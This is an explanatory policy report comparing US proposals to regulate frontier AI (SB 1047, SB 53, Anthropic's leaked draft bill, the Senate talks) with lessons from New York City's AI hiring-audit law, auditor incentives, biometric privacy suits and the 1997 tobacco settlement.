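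The sponsors kept supporting the weakened bill, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had campaigned for it. Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, even if nobody used them for anything risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

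Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his work on the bill in a long post on X in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 printed a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei wrote that he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, sketched several alternative structures himself, and drafted most of the company's letter. He believed the original version could never have become law, because every large AI company hated it and the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of those companies was neutral. He was surprised that safety advocates attacked Anthropic over the letter. He thought many of them did not understand the politics and had unintentionally helped the anti-regulation coalition that shaped the next two years by promoting too strong a bill as one camp's cause.

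The veto supports the first part of his argument, since a governor who rejected the weaker bill would surely have rejected the stronger one. But the concessions also failed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to soften the other companies' opposition and nearly succeeded, until they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. His claim about the coalition is much harder to check, because companies and investors who disliked that bill might have organised against a mild one too.

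### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year to the day after the veto. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not mislead the public about these risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its shutdown requirement, and the power to seek an injunction against a dangerous model.

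Encode and Economic Security Project Action, which had sponsored the earlier bill, also sponsored this one, along with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Others on the safety side thought it was weak, and Amodei complained in his December post that people accused Anthropic of backing a diluted law. He said that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, which was one of the sources for the bill, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large company would be neutral. These critics seem to have been more disappointed in the law than opposed to it. It took away no protection that Californians already had, and California could add to it later.

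Amodei also argued that SB 53 helped stronger bills advance. He wrote that after it passed, Anthropic could promote tougher bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country. He is describing his own strategy, so his account may be biased, but Illinois did later require audits that California had left out. A weak first law doesn't necessarily lock in weak rules when other legislatures can still act.

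### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted more than disclosure. That month Amodei published an essay on AI policy, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal with it, the Advanced AI Framework. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he had thought the risks too unclear for precise rules until Mythos disrupted cybersecurity around the world. In the essay he compared AI models to aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would go through mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), the government could block a model based on the results, with safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

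On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal judge could order the block, at the request of the Commerce Department, which would have to argue the case on its own. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

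The draft's power to block a model is much narrower than the June proposal's. The draft dropped automated research from the list of dangers that could justify a block. An outside test could have been the basis for a block under the June proposal, but under the draft it was only the starting point for the department's work. The aircraft comparison suggests that the company should have to show its model is safe, but the draft put the burden of proof on the government.

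Safety advocates criticised the draft within hours, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected their main objections. The department would have to make a detailed case of its own, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. A judge reviewing an agency's decision normally accepts its findings of fact if the evidence reasonably supports them, because the agency has the experts. Under the draft, a judge with no technical background would weigh the government's experts against the company's as if they were equally impartial.

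The court would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the government would first have to prove a danger of mass death or enormous damage, and a judge is unlikely to forget that when weighing the harm of an order. The rule against deference would probably determine the outcome of more cases than the omission would.

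### Harder than it is today?

Calvin also made a stronger claim, that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. Judging that claim requires knowing what governments can do now.

The federal government has already withdrawn a model in practice, through June's export-control order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department later lifted that order (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Since then the administration has set up its own framework for model releases, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

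Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days of the leak. He wrote that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would add a court procedure to the tools Washington used in June, and the claim that it would make a model harder for the federal government to stop looks wrong. But the text may not support him, because it also forbade any other agency or official to suspend a model, and a company's lawyers would cite that sentence.

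Calvin's claim holds up much better for the states. Today a state legislature may pass a law that lets officials block a dangerous model, and a state court may try to stop a company from endangering the public. Hashim read the draft as written to prevent both when the reason was catastrophic risk. In exchange, the states would get a federal power that could be used only in an emergency. Calvin could therefore sponsor SB 53, which creates no power to block models, and still be "viscerally angry" about a bill that does, because SB 53 left every other way of stopping them in place.

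The draft would also have been hard to strengthen later. It did not let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model, and with state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute thought that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least let the federal rules change over time.

Critics liked parts of the draft. Hashim thought its rules on company security, escaped models and automated research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk, judged the draft stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. But he wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law.

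### What Anthropic said afterwards

Anthropic's account of the draft changed over the following weeks. A spokesperson first told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Cimino then described it as the June framework put into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and said it did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces Cimino's statement and answers it point by point.

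Cimino promised to rewrite the clause on state laws so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He promised only to keep talking about blocking. He defended the court requirement as a safeguard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also defended the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which Anthropic had taken from California law, but conceded that it was probably time to revisit them.

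The numbers come from SB 53, but that law uses them for a different purpose, to define the risks that a company must plan for. SB 53 covers risks that are foreseeable and material, whereas Anthropic's draft covered those that were foreseeable and imminent. A high threshold in a disclosure law means that companies write about fewer dangers. In the draft, it would have limited what the government could stop.

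Mowshowitz wanted the sequence reversed, so that the government could take a model down first and argue afterwards. He thought this already happened in practice, as the June order showed, but without proper procedure. He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court. He also took the risk of political abuse seriously, especially the use of threats. Hashim suspected that Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself after an administration he called capricious had targeted it.

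Later that month Amodei replied at length to Calvin, who had listed the draft among several signs that the company was drifting from its mission. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better, but listed costly decisions it had made for the sake of safety.

Amodei went further in the December post, which answered a complaint from Bullock. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, Bullock said that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation and that people should now judge the company by what it did. Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill and that the clause overriding state laws was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was never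 a serious attempt to pass a law. The spokesperson's first statement is hard to reconcile with this account, and congressional staff who received the text could reasonably have taken it for what the company wanted.

Amodei also doubted whether Anthropic would write legislative text again, since an informal framework that members of Congress could draw on might work better. The rewrite that Cimino promised may therefore never appear. Amodei instead committed to supporting bills that match the five principles in his November essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists these as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. In December he described pacing the frontier as blocking models on safety grounds, and said that federal law should mainly set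 minimum standards for the states.

### Amodei's case for judges

Amodei still held that the government should have to go to court to block a model, and he used this as his example of a position that looks self-serving but isn't. He argued that an agency that can block any model it likes never has to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving models too easily. An agency that has to explain itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous, so the court requirement may be stricter in practice than it sounds.

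He is partly right. An unpublished release framework run from the White House is an example of the undisciplined process he has in mind, and it could let a favored company through as easily as it could punish a disfavored one. But the Food and Drug Administration is a large exception to his general rule. It can refuse to approve any new drug, and the company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective, yet people complain far more often that the agency is too slow and demanding than that it is lax. It also has to give reasons, and a company can challenge its decisions in court, so judges can review an agency's decisions without the agency having to win in court before it acts.

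Judging by its letters, Anthropic had not settled how dangerous a model must be before the government could block it. On October 15, the day before the leak, it wrote to Newsom, who had convened a panel of experts on AI safety requirements. According to Rozen, it proposed that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds that it poses a "serious risk". That standard would cover many more models than one requiring an imminent risk of 50 casualties. In the same letter, Anthropic argued against requiring companies to build "kill switches" for whole models, because they could give officials "a false sense of reassurance". SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. Anthropic preferred narrower measures, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

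### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with a stronger blocking power. Thune is the Republican majority leader, Cruz is the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar is a Democrat. The senators have not published any text. Most of what is known comes from Senate aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. Stan (2026) summarised the Reuters reports in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

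The bill would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company, rather than the government, would then have to sue in federal court, as Mowshowitz wanted. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. The bill would also override state AI laws.

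Much of the disagreement was about who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz said he was interested in catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a narrower focus than most safety advocates want. During the talks, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent senators their September letter of minimum conditions. They did not ask for a power to block a model but insisted that states stay free to add rules, so a Senate bill with a strong blocking power and a broad override of state rules could easily have split them.

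On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Congress then left for its pre-election break, and Rozen reported on October 28 that lawmakers had not moved forward. Nothing reported by early December suggests that they have done so since. Little time remains, because a new Congress with a Democratic House takes over in January 2027 and the negotiators would have to start again.

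### One model under each text

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model before release and finds that it can guide someone with ordinary biology training through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The developer's safeguards stop casual attempts but not persistent ones. The evaluator rates the model dangerous but can't call the danger imminent, because it knows of nobody planning an attack. The developer wants to release the model next month.

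| Text | Who decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as amended (vetoed 2024) | A judge, if the attorney general sues | The judge can block release if the risk is unreasonable, but the state can't seek a fine yet |
| SB 53 (in force) | The company | The company can release the model |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | The government, using outside tests | The government can block release |
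| Anthropic's October 2026 draft | A judge, if the Commerce Department petitions | The company can release the model |
| Senate proposal (no text) | The government, with a challenge in court | The government can probably block release while the company sues |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July 2026) | Federal officials | Officials can probably order a shutdown, since the bill covers models that put human life at risk |
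| Existing export controls | The Commerce Department | The department can cut off foreign users, which in June led to withdrawal for everyone |

The table omits the June Obernolte–Trahan draft because Hadfield and Bullock could not agree on what it would do in this situation. SB 53 is slightly stronger than the table suggests, because a company breaks the law if it releases a model with this ability after promising not to in its own plan. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer, and the company could have avoided making that promise by writing a vaguer plan.

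Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department might not learn of the problem in time. The evaluator had to warn the department within 72 hours if it found an imminent risk of a listed kind, but this model's listed risk is not imminent. California could not suspend the model, because the draft would have barred states from doing so on these grounds.

A better definition of "imminent" would fix much of this. Cimino compared the draft to the federal workplace safety law. Under that law, a judge can act against a danger that could kill someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it, and can issue a short emergency order without hearing the employer first. The test is whether waiting would make the remedy useless. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, no order can recall the copies after publication. By the workplace test, the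 danger is therefore arguably imminent on the day before release, even if the attack is years away. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can still withdraw it later, so the case for stopping it at once is weaker.

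## Mandatory audits and who controls the auditor

Many proposals for stopping a dangerous AI model depend on an outside evaluator who finds the danger and reports it honestly. The company being evaluated usually pays that evaluator. New York City has run a system like this for hiring software since 2023, and researchers and state auditors have checked how well it works.

An audit mandate is a law that makes a company submit a product or practice to an outside check. Legislators must decide which companies and products it covers and what standard the auditor applies. The standard may be a fixed limit, the company's own promises, or only a requirement to measure and publish. Legislators must also decide who picks and pays the auditor, and what happens after a bad finding. One weak choice can undo the others. For example, an honest auditor with a strict standard does little if most companies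 can decide that the law does not apply to them.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Employers use software to score, rank and filter job applicants, and software trained on past hiring decisions can repeat the discrimination in them. In 2020 Laurie Cumbo, majority leader of the New York City Council, sponsored a bill to require "bias audits" of these tools. That November a dozen civil rights groups warned that it might "rubber-stamp" biased software, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *12 Civil Rights Groups Warn NYC Legislation May 'Rubberstamp' Biased A.I* (2020). The signatories included the AI Now Institute and the New York Civil Liberties Union, CBS News reported. The groups wanted the law to cover more kinds of software and more steps in hiring, with heavier penalties and a private right of action for rejected applicants.

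At that point the groups still hoped to fix the bill. Their letter, *RE: Int. 1894-2020* (2020), commended Cumbo and asked the council to make employers correct disparities, not just measure them. A February 2021 letter to the council about disability, from twenty groups and published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), noted that the draft would have tested hiring tools against every employment discrimination law that applied in the city, including those protecting disabled people. By April some labor and civil society groups had given up on audits. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020* asked instead for a complete moratorium on the tools, because they also affected wages, schedules and firings.

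City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the council passed that November, covers only hiring and promotion and requires auditors to test only for discrimination by race, ethnicity and sex. Alexandra Givens, the president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2021) that auditing for bias was a good approach but that the city had chosen a weak and vague standard. She feared that audits would give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. An opinion article in Gotham Gazette argued that the bill would make matters worse. The mayor let the bill become law without signing it.

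Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, defended the law as a first step. In NYU Tandon's *New York City moves to regulate how AI is used in hiring*, she agreed that it had loopholes but called it "much better than not having a law", and thought nobody would learn how to regulate these tools without trying. In NYU Tandon's *New York City to require bias audits of AI-type HR technology*, she added that the law would at least let applicants know about the software and give them a limited way to challenge it. Both sides wanted less discrimination by software, but they disagreed about whether a weak audit would lead to a better one or excuse the city from requiring one.

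The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the result. Using the tool may still violate federal law.

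The employer chooses and pays the auditor and posts a summary of the audit on its website. It also tells applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $1,500 for each day of violation.

### How the rules narrowed the law

The council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which published two drafts before adopting final rules in 2023. The most important detail was the meaning of "substantially assist", because the law covers only software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

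An employer might score applicants on software output, an interview and a work sample. The law does not apply if each counts for a third, but it does if the software counts for 34% and the others for 33% each. The software and its bias are the same in both cases, and only the employer knows the weights.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues analyzed the 46 comments from the last round of public consultation, 13 of them from civil society organizations. Those groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. The researchers also interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. By then some civil society groups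 wanted to revise the law and others wanted to repeal it.

The final rules went against employers in some ways. They widened the definition of machine learning, and they bar anyone who helped build a tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either from auditing it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, had asked the city to set standards for auditors as well, but the rules require no license or qualification. They also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

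### What employers did

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked compliance with the law about four months after it took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for the required documents as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The 391 employers were chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Eighteen had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

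The low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software was exempt, or might have posted the audit where they could not find it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell how many companies are breaking the law, even though they can count those that comply. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and it probably overstates compliance because the researchers included employers they already knew had published audits. Of the 26 companies that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Groups opposed to the "substantially assist" test had predicted that companies would say this.

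The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and her colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has good reason not to publish a bad ratio, because it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination and the law offers no safe harbor in return. The employer may expect a lawsuit to cost more than the city fine, which could not exceed $547,500 a year even in theory.

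For a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors were not clearing every tool, and some employers published unflattering numbers. But the numbers were often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. If these applicants had all belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%. At least one audit used applicant scores generated by a random number function.

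The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The office found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department received only two complaints about such software in that period, Hoodline (2026) reported. It checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

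The department had drawn those 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so it could not have caught one that published nothing. Complaints won't expose such a company either, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department refused to start looking for violators on its own initiative, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, is one of the largest auditors under the law, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business.

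The opponents were right that the law would do little to constrain employers, though "rubber stamp" doesn't quite describe the result, since most employers never sought an audit. The supporters were partly right too. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the software in the city even though nobody was enforcing the law. Auditors told Groves and her colleagues that the process had made some clients examine their tools for the first time. Researchers also now know much more about how to write such a law. Gerchick and her colleagues recommend, for example, a public repository of audits and testing for more kinds of discrimination. Nobody knows whether applicants face less discrimination, because the law does not produce the data needed to tell.

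The city has been slow to use these lessons. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and refer cases for enforcement, according to Hoodline. Neither measure would change what the audit measures or which software it covers.

### Why a paid auditor may go easy

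An auditor whom the client hires each year wants to be hired again. A strict audit takes up the client's time and can embarrass it, and the client can switch to another auditor. This can lower standards even if no one lies. The auditor can accept a convenient set of data, leave out an awkward test, or describe a doubtful result favorably. Over several years, strict firms lose customers to lenient ones.

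New York's rules bar an auditor from owning shares in a client but let it depend on the client's fees. One auditor told Groves and her colleagues that a firm acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", since the city gave little guidance on choosing data. Other auditors also sold advice to their clients, and two said this work paid better. In financial auditing, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors to sell certain other services to their audit clients. The market for bias audits was also small, with three firms producing more than half of the reports that Gerchick and her colleagues collected. One auditor that graded tools as having "passed" never published a failure.

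Some auditors disagreed that keeping their distance from clients leads to better work. One needed to work closely with clients to improve their records, because the quality of the audit depended on the data. Vendors often refused to hand over information, and they may show less of the product to an auditor they distrust. A rule that forbids any help to clients could therefore keep auditors independent but leave them with little to examine.

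The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013 and cited by Wright and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution. The result may not transfer fully to AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a company has done enough to stop its model from helping a terrorist.

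### Illinois and the auditors of frontier AI

Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, which check whether each company is following its own safety policy. Its transparency duties copy those in California's and New York's laws. The House passed it unanimously in May 2026. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with the Secure AI Project, which had also backed the California and New York laws. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it.

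Illinois avoided the worst problem with New York City's law. The Illinois law applies to the largest frontier developers whatever they use their models for, so a developer can't escape it by adjusting how much weight it gives to a piece of software. The audit standard is weaker because auditors check a company against its own policy. They can confirm that the company kept its promises, but a company that promises little will pass easily.

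Bullock also thinks it will be a problem that the developer pays the auditor, since the law requires only that the auditor have "demonstrated competence". He predicts a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Only a possible lawsuit after something went wrong would then discourage a developer from hiring a lenient auditor. He calls the audit provisions well designed and does not blame their drafters, but he objects that Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules and lacks the staff to supervise technology companies in other states.

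New York City's experience supports part of this argument. Bias auditors had no accreditation and little supervision, and the quality of their work varied widely. But the city's department had the power to write rules and used it to exempt much of the software the law might have covered. Rulemaking helps only if the agency wants a strict system and can resist companies that oppose one.

The federal plan was designed to address the conflict of interest directly. The June 2026 draft would have let the Commerce Department's AI center revoke evaluators' licenses and make them disclose their funders, and the FRONTIER Act kept licensed evaluators. Developers would still hire their evaluators, but an evaluator that went easy on one client could lose its license and all its clients. That gives evaluators a much stronger incentive to be strict than Illinois does, as long as the government is willing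 to revoke licenses.

The June draft also left the consequences of a bad finding unclear, so Bullock thought a developer might satisfy the law by hiring the evaluator, opening its records and ignoring the advice. The draft would have made evaluators immune from lawsuits over the models they audited. Few firms would risk ruin by certifying a frontier model without that protection, but it would have removed the one restraint that Bullock expected to work in Illinois. The system would then have depended almost entirely on the licensing office to keep evaluators honest.

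Other state proposals address smaller parts of the problem. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct to it. A registry makes bad auditors easier to identify, which helps honest firms that compete on reputation, but it does not test competence, and clients still choose and pay their auditors. A Massachusetts proposal would require frequent evaluations of frontier models, which developers release and modify much faster than an annual audit can follow. Frequent evaluations would not by themselves reduce the evaluator's incentive to please the developer, and could strengthen it, because an evaluator with regular work from one developer has more to lose by offending it.

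Safety advocates mostly agreed that outside audits were worth having but disagreed over whether to give up state audits for federal ones. Hadfield wanted Congress to proceed with the June draft, while Carson objected that under the July bill Illinois would lose its audits before federal evaluators were ready. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project thought the Illinois law gave advocates "a stronger hand to play" in negotiations with Congress. On that view, even a flawed state audit is useful because any federal bill then has to offer something better. Transformer named accreditation of auditors as a possible next step for the states, which would fix part of what Bullock dislikes about the Illinois law without federal action.

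Legislators could also copy the Gujarat experiment by having developers pay into a common fund and an agency assign evaluators and pay them from it. This would do more than licensing to remove evaluators' incentive to please the developers they inspect. But it would also let officials choose who inspects which company, and an administration could send a hostile evaluator to a developer it disliked. Anthropic, which had to withdraw a model from the public after an export-control order in June, would have reason to worry about that. Random assignment would reduce the danger, but only if there were enough qualified evaluators.

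## Liability shields and the right to sue

A lawsuit can punish a careless company even if its auditor was lenient and the regulator never noticed a problem. The injured person has a reason to pursue the case, and a court can force the company to hand over documents that no inspector has seen. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives two reasons for holding companies liable: victims can recover their losses, and companies that expect to pay for harm take more care to avoid it.

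One way legislators can weaken this check is to create a new duty without a private right of action, so that only a government office can enforce it. People who get hurt can still bring older claims, such as negligence (harm through carelessness) and product liability (harm from defective products). Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's audit law, for example, and Legal Examiner pointed out that anyone an AI system harms has to rely on existing law.

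Legislators can also take away claims that victims could already bring. Immunity blocks a type of claim, and a safe harbor blocks it only for companies that meet stated conditions. An advocacy group may reluctantly accept a law with no private right of action, since victims are no worse off than before, and still fight a shield that takes away claims they had.

A serious argument for liability shields is that they make legal costs more predictable. Lawsuits are slow, and two juries can reach opposite verdicts about the same product. A company that can't predict its legal costs may concede a great deal for certainty, perhaps by accepting rules that it could otherwise block. Safety advocates have to decide whether those rules are worth more than the lawsuits.

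### The same duty in Illinois and Texas

Illinois passed a law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, in 2008, and Texas passed a similar one in 2009. Both require companies to tell people and get their consent before collecting the data. In Illinois, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or intentionally. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

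Facebook scanned faces in users' photos to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, and the company eventually settled for $650 million, or roughly $400 for each person who filed a claim. The Texas attorney general first brought a case under his state's law in 2022, 13 years after it passed, when he sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, which went to the state and not to the people in the photos.

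The Texas penalty was more than twice as large, so an attorney general can be a powerful enforcer. But for 13 years companies in Texas had little reason to worry about the law, because enforcement depended on whether one official made it a priority.

The Illinois law had the opposite problem. Workers sued employers over fingerprint time clocks, often without showing that the scans had harmed them. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. Legislators responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award. They kept the right to sue, which suggests that a legislature can often deal with excessive awards without giving the attorney general sole power to enforce the law.

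### The tobacco deal of 1997

The best-documented split over lawsuits began in secret in 1997, by which time 41 states had sued cigarette companies, mostly to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. On April 3, the chief executives of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Virginia, according to Stan Shatenstein's *Smoke in their eyes*, a review of a book about the fight. Matthew Myers, the general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, was the only representative of a health group there.

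The negotiators announced a deal on June 20. According to a US Senate committee report, cigarette companies would pay up to $368 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall by set amounts. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress*, the industry would get immunity from class actions, in which many people sue together. Smokers could still sue individually for their actual losses, but they could not seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant, for the companies' past conduct. The companies' total annual lawsuit payments would also be capped.

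Few smokers could have afforded to sue Philip Morris individually, so the ban on class actions would have ended many claims in practice. Those smokers had no part in the talks. At a US House of Representatives hearing on these terms, the chair hoped that Congress could give the industry certainty with "less violence to the rights of third parties". The deal needed an act of Congress to take effect, so the health groups had to decide whether to support one.

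Myers saw the talks as a chance that might never come again. That April, Novelli and Myers (1997) explained in *Tobacco Settlement Talks* that Myers had joined the talks so that the opportunity for fundamental change would not be "lost or compromised away". Cigarette companies had fought lawsuits for four decades and paid smokers practically nothing, so the right to sue, which Myers was willing to limit, had not yet been worth much. The FDA had issued rules in 1996 against marketing tobacco to children, but the companies were arguing in court that it had no authority to do so, and only Congress could remove that doubt. Myers turned out to be right about the danger, because in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FDA could not regulate tobacco under existing law.

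### Two kinds of opponent

Some activists wanted no deal at all. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the settlement was a trick that the industry's lobbyists would turn into a victory. According to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), his side wanted to drive the companies into bankruptcy and trusted cities and states more than the federal government. One group picketed Myers's office with leaflets showing his face and the words "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH."

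C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had run the FDA when it issued its tobacco rules, wanted a federal law. At the request of members of Congress from both parties, they led the Advisory Committee on Tobacco Policy and Public Health, which brought together major health groups and reported in July 1997. They argued that Congress should decide tobacco policy itself instead of approving a contract that lawyers had drawn up in private. *Reinventing American Tobacco Policy*, an editorial they wrote with the editor of the medical journal JAMA, called the settlement "a wish list of the parties involved" and said it aimed too low. They wanted higher cigarette prices and full FDA authority, and saw no need to offer the industry concessions in return.

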